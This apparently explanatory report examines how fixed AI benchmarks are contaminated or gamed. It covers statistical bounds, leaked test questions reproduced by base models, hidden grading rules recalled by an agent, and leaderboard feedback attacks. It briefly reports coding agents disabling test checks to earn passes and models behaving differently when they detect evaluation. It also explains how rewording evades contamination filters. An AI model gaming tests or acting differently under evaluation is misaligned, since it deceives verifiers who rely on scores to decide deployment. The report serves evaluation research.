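# Manipulating fixed AI evaluation sets, and what commitments to held-out data can and cannot prevent

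## What a test score is evidence of

People compare artificial intelligence models mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and usually a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. The ideas behind benchmarking date from as early as 1959, but it became the norm only after the US defence research agency DARPA adopted it in the late 1980s. By then, DARPA had spent years funding machine translation and object recognition projects that promised much and produced little. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that the agency then set narrow problems, made the training data public, and graded every system on data that its builders had not seen.

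This report distinguishes three parties. The trainer builds the model and gains from a high score. The evaluator writes, keeps or runs the test. The verifier is anyone who must decide whether to believe a reported score without having run the test, such as a hospital buying a transcription system. One organisation often holds two of these roles. A company that downloads a public benchmark, runs it on its own new model and publishes the result in its launch announcement is both trainer and evaluator, so the verifier has to rely on the company's own report. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses similar groups, namely developers, third-party evaluators, and readers of evaluation reports such as procurement specialists.

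Buyers, investors and governments already use benchmark scores to make decisions, as Song, Yan and colleagues note in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026). Regulators are also giving more weight to independent tests before a model's release, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A misleading score can therefore lead to a system being deployed when it shouldn't be.

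Most benchmarks are fixed evaluation sets, meaning the questions stay the same from one model to the next. This lets people compare this year's model with one from three years ago, and nobody has to pay experts to write and check new questions for every release. New benchmarks also borrow from old ones. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 38.2% reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

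Statisticians' rule was to keep the test set locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet for anyone to use as often as they liked. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that the field advanced anyway. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. The essay defends this reuse on the grounds that rankings hold up. A model that beats another on one image benchmark tends to beat it elsewhere, even though the accuracies themselves do not carry over. This supports the claim that one model is better than another, but not the claim that a model gets 80% of such questions right. Language models now train on huge crawls of the web, so the evaluator no longer knows what a model has seen, which puts even the rankings in doubt.

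### From the test questions to unseen ones

A test score is useful mainly as an estimate of how well a model will answer the questions users ask later. Held-out data, meaning test questions that played no part in training or choosing the model, can provide this estimate. As the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, if test questions and future questions come from the same source, the model's result on a held-out question has the same probability distribution as its result on a future one. The average over the test therefore estimates the average over everything else from that source.

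NIST, in *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because any estimate of generalised accuracy has additional uncertainty from which questions were selected.

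Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how much that luck can matter for one model fixed in advance. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) sets out the argument for held-out data. Fix the model, and mark each of $m$ questions 1 if it answers correctly and 0 if not. The questions are independent draws from one source and the model does not change in response to them, so the marks are independent draws too, and the mean of each is the model's true accuracy $p$. Averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1 rarely stray far from their mean. For the measured accuracy $\hat p$ and any margin $\varepsilon$,

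$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Set the right-hand side equal to the risk of error that one will tolerate, $\delta$, and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 500 questions and a 5% risk of error, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln 40 / 1000} \approx 0.061$, or about 6 points. A model that scored 80% therefore has a true accuracy between roughly 74% and 86%, with 95% confidence. This means that if an evaluator drew many sets of 500 questions, at most about one in twenty would give a score more than 6.1 points from the true accuracy. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge with 14,042 questions, the margin is about 1.1 points. These margins are wide because the bound holds for any true accuracy. The usual normal approximation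 gives about 3.5 points for a score of 80% on 500 questions. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

This calculation doesn't depend on the model's size or training method, but it does require a model fixed in advance. A program that is just a lookup table of the 500 test answers scores 100%, which the formula converts to a true accuracy of at least 94%, yet the program can only guess on a new question. The formula doesn't apply because the test questions shaped the program, so its marks are not independent draws with the true accuracy as their mean. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives the same warning that the bound is not automatically guaranteed when one sample is used both to fit and to test a classifier. A trainer who tries many models on the same questions and keeps the best also needs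 a wider margin, because the calculation covers only a single model.

The assumption that test questions are drawn at random is also doubtful, even when everyone is honest. About 17% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used random sampling. For the rest, it is often unclear what larger set of questions the benchmark is meant to sample.

### The argument behind "scored 80%"

A verifier who reads "scored 80%" usually wants to conclude that the model has the capability the test is meant to measure, at about that level, and will show it in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of such reasoning as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where a measurement ($M$) and added assumptions ($A$) together imply an inference ($I$). For a reported test score, there are five added assumptions.

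1. The questions were unseen. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a public model from Baidu, answered a problem from the coding test HumanEval and then wrote out the next four problems word for word, down to a typo, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents.
2. Nobody used the score as feedback. In a task that Prasad, Anto and colleagues built for *BAITBENCH* (2026), the correct answers are coin flips, so an agent that climbs well above 50% by adjusting its predictions to the public score will fall back to chance on fresh data.
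3. Whoever ran the test computed the score truthfully. Evaluation logs from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation include coding agents that disabled the checks in a test and so earned a pass without doing the task.
4. The questions are sound and represent the capability. The AIME mathematics exam forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and Bean and colleagues warn that a score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers.
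5. The model in use behaves as the tested one did. Some models can tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to the press release that the news agency AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

Hoeffding's bound requires the model to be "fixed in advance" with respect to the test questions, and the premises about unseen questions and feedback together ensure this. Truthful computation ensures that the score used in the formula is the average of the marks. A verifier who can rely on these premises and on random sampling may believe that the tested model would get 74% to 86% of similar questions right. To extend this conclusion from similar questions to the capability, the verifier also needs the premise about sound and representative questions, and extending it from the tested model to the product requires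 the premise about behaviour in use.

Going from a test score to a claim about a capability or a product takes large assumptions beyond the statistics. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings often correlated as strongly between tests of supposedly different capabilities as between tests of the same one. A benchmark labelled "reasoning" may therefore not isolate reasoning. The product can also differ from the tested model in ordinary ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists the prompt, the software around the model and the computation allowed per answer.

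Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps of such an inference to the spans of a bridge, where a single failing span can leave the conclusion unsupported even if the others hold. A perfectly secret test set, for example, is no help if the grader accepts wrong answers. A failed premise does not prove the conclusion false, though. A model that trained on the test questions may still be able to solve new ones, but its score is no longer evidence that it can.

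### Accident and intent

A trainer can break these premises without meaning to. Web crawls pick up benchmark questions that people have posted and discussed, and Song and colleagues add that distillation (training one model on another's output) and synthetic data can spread reworded versions. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower process, in which researchers keep techniques that raise the score on a popular benchmark until the techniques themselves fit that benchmark. Other trainers will break the premises on purpose, since they gain from the score.

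The bound holds only if the model does not depend on the questions, and a test question in the training data breaks that independence whether a careless crawl collected it or an engineer pasted it in. The motive does affect the remedy. An honest trainer who finds test questions in the training data will delete them, so good filtering software helps a lot. A trainer who wants to inflate the score can reword the questions until the filter misses them, so a verifier who cannot rule this out needs safeguards that work even when the trainer is trying to evade them.

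### Contamination and test-specific optimisation

Contamination means that test questions, answers or hidden grading rules entered a model's training data, whether or not anyone intended it. Test-specific optimisation means training towards a test's format, topics or grader without using its actual questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls these "benchleaking" and "benchmaxxing" and links each to different evidence. A contaminated model may reproduce test items that appear nowhere in its input. An optimised model scores high on the familiar test but lower on altered or newly written versions. This drop is weaker evidence, because a model that had memorised the answers would also score lower on those versions.

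In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that preparing a model for the type of task in a test is not malpractice and is probably unavoidable, but that it still distorts comparisons. This differs from training on the test questions themselves, which most people regard as cheating. The researchers compared 56 base models (models without later instruction training) from before and after November 2023. At equal training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, the lead shrank to about half a point. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the original lead, because on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear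 lead until the researchers recast the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

Contamination violates the assumption that the questions were unseen. Test-specific optimisation weakens the assumption that the test represents the capability, even if the questions were unseen, because a model drilled on one format can do well on the test and less well on the same problems in another form.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, offer a usable rule for sorting cases by whether withholding the test questions would have prevented the exposure. Withholding them would have worked if a question reached the training data in any form, even translated or partly paraphrased, and such cases are direct contamination. They count five routes by which answers can reach a model as contamination, and argue that a private test set closes only this one. *Soft contamination*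 examines cases that are harder to classify, in which a training item matches a test question in substance but shares none of its wording. Such an item may also help a model on other questions from the same test, and secrecy would not have kept it out if somebody wrote it independently.

### Why the score cannot identify the failure

Suppose models A, B and C each score 400 out of 500, or 80%, on a test. Model A can solve 80% of questions of this kind. Model B can solve 60%, but half the test was in its training data, so it recalls 250 answers and works out 150 of the remaining 250. Model C can also solve 60%, but a faulty grader marks 100 of its wrong answers as correct. The score is a total that doesn't record how each mark was earned, so it can't distinguish these models. Angulo and colleagues call capability and leakage "observationally equivalent" for this reason. A score depends jointly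 on the system, the testing software, the effort allowed, the sample of questions and the extent of contamination, but leaderboards publish only the model and the score.

Telling these cases apart requires information beyond the score. Prasad and colleagues compared results on public data with results on a hidden test set. On their coin-flip task, runs that the judges classed as cheating scored a median of 25 percentage points lower on the hidden data, compared with half a point lower for the other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so these figures illustrate the gap but do not independently confirm the verdicts. Song and colleagues instead damaged the test questions by deleting and rewriting parts of each one. Where a model did better on the damaged versions than on the intact ones, they judged that it had more likely remembered test material.

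An ordinary verifier has no hidden test set and may not be able to run the model, so they depend on what the trainer and the evaluator can prove about their own conduct. For example, either one can publish a commitment before the test, which is a short value that fixes a dataset or a model without revealing it.

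## Training on the test questions

A trainer who puts test questions into the training data breaks the first condition, that the questions were unseen. This can happen during pre-training, when a model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words, most of them from the web. It can also happen during post-training, when the trainer turns the resulting base model into an assistant or agent, partly by rewarding it for completed tasks. The test material can be a question copied word for word, reworded, or translated. For coding tasks, it can also be the hidden tests that grade the answer.

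### How exam questions get through the data pipeline

Test questions can end up in training data by accident. For *GAPERON* (2025), Godey, Antoun and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo-1 and OLMo-2, two generations of an open language model, for the questions in MMLU. They found exact copies of about 1% of the questions in OLMo-1's data and 24% in OLMo-2's. One educational website had posted a large part of the electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations, and a web crawl had collected it. These estimates are rough because the search missed copies with different formatting and counted stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" as matches.

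The increase may come from quality filtering. Trainers usually score web pages with a small classifier and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions among 99,965 ordinary web pages and ranked them all with four such classifiers. The classifier behind OLMo-2's data ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. A trainer who kept only the top 5% would keep all of those questions but remove about 95% of the other pages, making leaked questions about 20 times as common in the remaining data. This classifier was trained to favour text that resembles instruction data and popular explanations from a Reddit forum, and solved exam questions closely resemble both.

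It is harder to tell whether those copies raised the score. OLMo-2-7B did 6.2 points better on the MMLU questions in its training data than on the rest. But a model that Godey and colleagues trained on a different mix of data also did 6.2 points better on those same questions. The questions may just be easier, or the second model's data may also have contained many of them, since the team did not filter them out.

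### Base models that write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, has much more direct evidence, covering four public base models and 20 benchmarks. Evaluators usually test a base model by few-shot prompting, which means they show it a few solved examples and then a new question. They cut off the output after the answer. The researchers instead let each model keep writing until it reached a length limit. A base model tends to continue with more questions and answers of the same kind, which it normally makes up. If it writes out other questions from the same test, none of which were in the prompt, it almost certainly learned them in training.

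The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the correct answer, all in one item. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the full task description and the benchmark's own reference program, so a different working program did not count. For GSM8K, it had to reproduce the question and the final number.

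| Base model | HumanEval | GSM8K | OpenBookQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 34.6% |

*Share of each test set that the model reproduced in full. OpenBookQA tests elementary science, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.*

ERNIE often wrote the questions in their original order. In one OpenBookQA output, 14 of the next 15 items it wrote matched the test set completely. Scattered web pages would be unlikely to preserve that order, so the training data probably included a copy of the test file itself. The outputs don't show whether anyone at Baidu put it there deliberately.

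One benchmark, WinoGrande, produced false alarms because it consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model given one sentence can produce the other without having seen it before. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the benchmark, and the researchers do not treat this as evidence of a leak.

### Should a leaked question score zero?

To estimate how much of each model's score came from leaked questions, the researchers recomputed it with every leaked question marked wrong and the total number of questions unchanged. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first of the four models to last. Its HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66. Under looser matching rules, which do not require the model to reproduce the answer, the four models ranked in the same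 order and ERNIE scored even lower.

Giving zero credit for leaked questions is harsh, because it assumes the model could not have solved any of them without memorising them. An alternative is to drop those questions and score the model on the rest. The study's tables are enough for a rough estimate of that score. If a fraction $\ell$ of the test leaked and the Anti-Hack score is $a$, the score on the remaining questions is $a/(1-\ell)$.

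On GPQA, for example, ERNIE reproduced 155 of the 448 questions. It answered 118 of those correctly (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%). DeepSeek and MiMo reproduced none of the questions, and both scored 51% on the whole test. ERNIE's original score was 59% and its Anti-Hack score is 33%, but its real ability on such questions looks close to 50%, about the same as DeepSeek's and MiMo's. On GSM8K, ERNIE was right on about 86% of the questions it did not reproduce, compared with 91% overall, which is still level with the best of the other three models.

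| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | about 84 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | about 80 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | about 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | about 78 |

So ERNIE is either the best or the worst of the four, depending on which correction one chooses.

Dropping the leaked questions probably corrects too little, because the strict matching rule misses questions that the model has seen. HumanEval+ has the same 164 questions as HumanEval with more thorough grading, but its reference programs can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduced both the question and the reference program in only 6.1% of cases, so nearly all of the questions count as clean under the strict rule. On MBPP, another set of short programming exercises, ERNIE scored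 about 92% on the questions it did not reproduce, while the other models scored between 72% and 77%. ERNIE may be better at programming, or may have trained on those questions too.

Giving zero credit therefore underestimates capability. It even deducts marks for WinoGrande, which accounts for about a third of the small amounts that DeepSeek and Hy3 lose. The evidence is enough to say that ERNIE has not earned its first place, but not that it is the weakest of the four.

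### Reworded and translated copies

Trainers who want to keep test questions out of the training data usually run an n-gram filter. It splits each test question into overlapping runs of $n$ consecutive words and discards any training document that contains one of those runs. This catches verbatim copies but can miss paraphrases, because it compares only wording. Suppose the test asks, "A baker sells 40 loaves a day at $3 each. How much does she take in a week?" A training document might ask for "the weekly revenue of a bakery that shifts forty three-dollar loaves daily". The two versions have no two consecutive words in common, yet a model that memorises the answer to one has the answer to the other. The filter would also miss a German translation. Yang and colleagues warned about this in 2023, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*.

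In July 2026 the developers of Soofi S, an open German and English model with German government funding, had to disclose that test questions from the GPQA benchmark had leaked into its training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) traces the leak to a dataset of paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks, which made up about 0.05% of the data pool for a late stage of pre-training. Many benchmarks publish separate training questions, but GPQA has none. Its whole test set is a single file, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The developers' software selected data by label, so it included the test questions, in reworded English and in machine-translated German. The same kind of labelling error let in three other benchmarks, but the developers had not reported scores on those.

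The developers had tested the model regularly during this stage without noticing the contamination. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or 22 more correct answers, but did not jump when the contaminated data was introduced. The gain of 11 points did not stand out, because under the same protocol HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and a science portion of MMLU by 9.0. Nobody can say how much of the GPQA-Diamond gain came from the leaked questions, because the developers had no clean run for comparison.

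Outsiders found the leak by reading the published dataset. If the developers had kept their data private, it might well have gone unnoticed.

Droste and colleagues removed the GPQA results, recomputed the averages for every model and released a corrected dataset. They now check each source against a list of approved training sets and use an n-gram filter to compare the final data with their test questions. The list fixes the actual mistake. The filter alone would probably have missed many of these questions because they were paraphrases.

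### Recalled fixes and hidden tests

Coding benchmarks can also leak the official solution and the tests that check it. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects and the code as it was before each fix. The model writes a change, and hidden tests check whether the change works. The projects' developers published their fixes long ago, in public code that many trainers use as training data.

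OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit in which GPT-5 probed GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for knowledge of the benchmark's tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, official fix and tests. It had 15 turns to question a model and could change its approach after each one. A judge model rated how much new information about the task appeared. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and OpenAI reviewed the published examples by hand.

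All three models reproduced material from some tasks. Given a task ID and a fragment of the description, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix to a login function in Django, a framework for building websites. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change in the astronomy library Astropy and the exact comment above it. Given only the ID of another Django task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

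OpenAI does not say for how many of the 500 tasks this worked, so the audit shows that each model had seen some of the answers, but not how much of its score they explain. The models could have learned the fixes from the projects' own code rather than from a copy of the benchmark. That would still count as contamination, because the answers would have been in the training data.

A model that has seen the answers gains the most on tasks with unfair tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a function with a particular name. A good programmer who has never seen the fix would probably fail such a task, but a model that has memorized the fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had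 considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

In November 2026, Schaeffer and Räuker of R40 Research described a more specific kind of recall in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*. They used Terminal-Bench, in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands on a computer. The agent cannot see the grading tests while it works, but someone training a model may be able to get them with the rest of the dataset. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its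 predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

Benchleaking repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. An automatic judge looked for hidden rules that appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything the agent had read while working. It found at least one in 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) for K3.1 Pro and in 1 of 63 (1.6%) for K3. If the two models were equally prone to this, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. In a second version, Benchleaking supplied the opening of the model's reasoning, worded so that the model would go on to list its instructions. The counts were then 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 (9.1%) for K3.

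One of these tasks asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gave no vocal ranges. K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. This isn't conclusive on its own, because a model might supply the customary ranges from music textbooks. A calculation of radioactivity in food provides stronger evidence. K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction on physical grounds, decided that its instructions prohibited it, although they did not, and submitted a value that the hidden test accepted.

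K3's results roughly show how often a model guesses a hidden rule or the judge makes a mistake. K3.1 Pro's rate was several times higher. This evidence is weaker than ERNIE's word-for-word copies, but it is hard to explain by general practice with similar tasks.

### What deliberate contamination does to a score

The investigators in all these cases had to infer from a finished model what it had been trained on. Godey and colleagues instead contaminated their own French-English models deliberately, so they knew what the training data contained. They took an 8-billion-parameter model late in pre-training and trained it on another 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, from a mix of ordinary text and benchmark test sets, including copies with the answer options in a different order. They tried several proportions of test data, up to 75%.

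The gains were smaller than one might expect. The model's average over English and French benchmarks rose from 57.0 to 65.2, and it matched Qwen-2-7B, an ordinary model of similar size, only once test data made up 16% of the mix. Even at the higher proportions, with hundreds of passes through the test questions, it did not reach perfect scores. Godey and colleagues think the ordinary text in the mix prevented complete memorisation. Above 75% test data, the model did memorise the questions, but its scores collapsed whenever the prompt's formatting differed slightly from the training copies.

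Their largest model, with 24 billion parameters, rose from 52.2% to 79.8% on MMLU. Mistral-Small, a far better model of the same size, scored 79.2%. A verifier looking for implausibly high scores would therefore see nothing odd in the contaminated model's result.

As the proportion of test data in the training mix rose to 50%, a judge model's ratings of the models' short-story continuations fell by roughly half a point each for coherence, style and originality, while ratings for grammar hardly changed. But the contaminated models improved on one of four benchmarks that the researchers had kept out of the mix. With 16% test data, the score on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, rose from 39.4% to 56.3%. The other three scores changed by less than two points. Practice on other multiple-choice exams probably explains part of the CareQA gain.

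### Comparing the test with a freshly written twin

One way to check a suspicious score is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K in 2024 with a set called GSM1k.

Comparing scores on old and new questions works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. Retro-Holdouts, another method from 2024, therefore tests whether the two sets are statistically distinguishable before comparing scores.

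Even a perfect twin misses moderate contamination. Suppose that both sets have 500 questions and that the model can really solve 80% of them. Chance alone can then separate the two scores by about 5 points, at 95% confidence:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.05.$$

Memorising an answer raises the score only if the model would otherwise have got that question wrong, which happens on one question in five. Memorising a fraction $f$ of the test therefore adds $0.2f$ to the score. A trainer could put a quarter of the questions in the training data, gain 5 percentage points, and still have about an even chance of passing the comparison.

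The CareQA result suggests that another weakness is that the gap understates contamination if training on test questions also helps with new questions in the same style, since the score on the twin then rises too. Test-specific optimisation can also produce a gap, and may explain why many agents' scores drop on MaxxBench, which alters familiar coding tasks.

### Why a clean result cannot prove absence

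Word-for-word recall like ERNIE's is close to proof of contamination, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that a probe that finds no match does not establish that the training data were clean.

A clean result should reassure a verifier more when the check was more likely to catch any contamination. If a check catches contamination with probability $q$ and never raises false alarms, a clean result multiplies the odds of contamination by $1-q$. For a verifier who starts at even odds, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is contaminated to about 9% if $q = 0.9$, but only to about 47% if $q = 0.1$.

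Nobody knows $q$ for a new model, and a dishonest trainer can lower it. They can reword the questions so that the model never learns the original text. They can also run every published probe before release and retrain until none of them detects the leak. In the Soofi case, tracking scores during training failed to catch a leak that nobody was trying to hide.

Publishing the training data helps, as it did there, but a verifier still has to trust that the trainer used exactly the published data. Godey and colleagues note that this is very difficult to check, because reproducing the model would require training on the same scale.

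### Why trainers have little reason to keep the data clean

Godey and colleagues faced this decision themselves. They were unsure whether removing test questions from their own data was in their interest, since they would be comparing their models with others whose developers might not have done the same. They decided against it. They also wrote down the incentive as a game, in which each trainer chooses a contamination level $c$ between 0 and 1. A trainer who contaminates at all receives

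$$m(c - \bar c) - \alpha c - \beta p(c) - \gamma.$$

The first term is the reward for outscoring competitors, whose average contamination level is $\bar c$. The second is the harm to the model's general quality. The third is the penalty for detection, $\beta$, times its probability, $p(c)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as contamination increases. The last, $\gamma$, is a fixed loss from contaminating. A trainer who doesn't contaminate avoids the last three terms and receives $-m\bar c$.

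Competitors' contamination lowers a trainer's payoff by the same amount whatever the trainer does, so the trainer's best choice does not depend on theirs. If the reward $m$ is no larger than the harm $\alpha$, no one contaminates. If it is larger, the difference is $\kappa = m - \alpha$. When the risk of detection rises at an increasing rate with contamination, the best positive level $c^*$ is where a little more contamination adds as much expected penalty as benefit, $\beta p'(c^*) = \kappa$. The trainer contaminates if the net gain, $\kappa c^* - \beta p(c^*)$, is at least the fixed cost $\gamma$.

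As an illustration with made-up numbers, let $p(c) = c^2$, $m = 10$, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Then $\kappa = 8$, the best level is $\kappa/2\beta = 0.2$, and the net gain is $\kappa^2/4\beta = 0.8$. This exceeds the fixed cost, so every trainer contaminates. But when all of them choose the same level, none outscores the others, so the first term is zero and each trainer's payoff is $-1.7$. If none had contaminated, each would have a payoff of zero. Even so, a trainer that stopped alone would do worse than by continuing.

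The payoffs in this model are assumptions, and some are doubtful. In the model, the benefit grows steadily with contamination, but in the team's own experiment the gains leveled off. The model's trainers also choose their level of contamination knowingly, which the Soofi developers did not.

In the model, contamination depends heavily on the penalty and the probability of detection. Doubling the penalty to 40 cuts the net gain to 0.4, which no longer covers the fixed cost, so contamination stops. If rewording the questions halves the probability of detection at every level of contamination, the best level doubles to 0.4 and the net gain doubles to 1.6.

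## Using reported scores as feedback

Keeping the test questions secret stops a trainer from training on them, but every reported score still reveals something about the answers. A trainer who uses scores to decide what to submit next breaks the condition that scores are not used as feedback. This leads to adaptive overfitting, in which the model fits the particular questions in the test and its score rises above its accuracy on new ones.

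### Beating a secret test by guessing

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a secret test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and the evaluator reports the score of any answer sheet. The trainer fills in 100 sheets by flipping coins and submits them. A random sheet gets 500 answers right on average, but a typical one scores about 13 above or below that. The trainer reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below 500, so a sheet with 487 right becomes one with 513 right. All the sheets are then at least as good as chance, and on average they get about 51.3% of the answers right.

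The trainer then answers each question with the majority vote of the 100 sheets. On average, about 51.3 sheets have the right answer to a question, but that number varies by chance by about 5 in either direction. The majority is wrong only when the number falls below 50, so it is right about 60% of the time. Blum and Hardt discard the bad sheets instead of reversing them, which leaves half as many votes and gives about 57%.

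The same reasoning gives the general formula. With $n$ questions, a reversed-if-necessary sheet is right on each with probability $\frac12 + 1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$. Over $k$ sheets, the right answer therefore leads the halfway mark by $k/\sqrt{2\pi n}$ votes on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}/2$. Dividing the lead by the standard deviation gives $\sqrt{2k/\pi n}$, and while this ratio is small, the normal distribution turns it into an accuracy of

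$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

The gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions roughly double it. Submitting the random answer sheet that scored highest works much less well. A submitter can also change one answer at a time and check whether the score changes.

| Submissions | Luckiest random sheet | One answer at a time | Majority vote |
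|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 55% | 60% |
| 400 | 55% | 70% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 100% | 79% |

*Expected score on 1,000 yes/no questions for a trainer who can only guess.*

An evaluator can defeat the one-at-a-time method by rounding scores to the nearest point, because a single answer moves the score by only 0.1. Rounding is much less effective against the majority vote. Blum and Hardt prove that the square-root growth persists even when reported scores are off by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 3 points here.

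These gains in score don't carry over to new questions. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The leaderboard score kept rising, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

### Picking the best of many variants

Few trainers would submit random answers, but nearly all build several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, which also inflates the score. Suppose a trainer tests 27 versions on the same 500 questions, and each version's true accuracy on questions of that kind is 70%. The standard deviation of each score is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/500} \approx 2.05$ points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version scores about 74%, or 4 points too high.

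Versions of one model usually get many of the same questions wrong, which reduces the effect. If their scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, to about 2 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers this similarity as a reason reusing a test set does less harm than expected.

Part of the winner's lead may also come from real differences in ability between versions. If true accuracy varied between versions about as much as scores vary by luck, the best of 27 would score almost 6 points above the average version, and about half of that lead would come from ability. The trainer would then have picked a better model, but its score would still overstate its accuracy.

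Hoeffding's bound extends to this case, provided that the trainer fixed all $k$ models before seeing any scores. The chance that at least one of them strays by $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, so the margin becomes

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 500 questions and a 5% risk of error, the margin rises from 6.1 points for one model to 9.1 for 100 models, and to only 13.2 for a million. A verifier who knows how many models the trainer tried can therefore account for them with a modestly wider margin.

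The correction fails when the trainer designs new models in response to earlier scores. In the majority-vote attack, the bound for 101 sheets on 1,000 questions gives a margin of 6.4 points. The 100 random sheets all stay within that margin, but the final sheet scores about 10 points above its true accuracy of 50%. The bound doesn't cover the final sheet because the trainer built it from the other scores instead of fixing it in advance. Covering it would require counting every sheet the trainer might have built from every possible series of scores. Each of the 100 scores can take 1,001 values, so there are $1001^{100}$ such series, and the formula then gives a useless margin of 59 points.

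### Baidu and the ImageNet server

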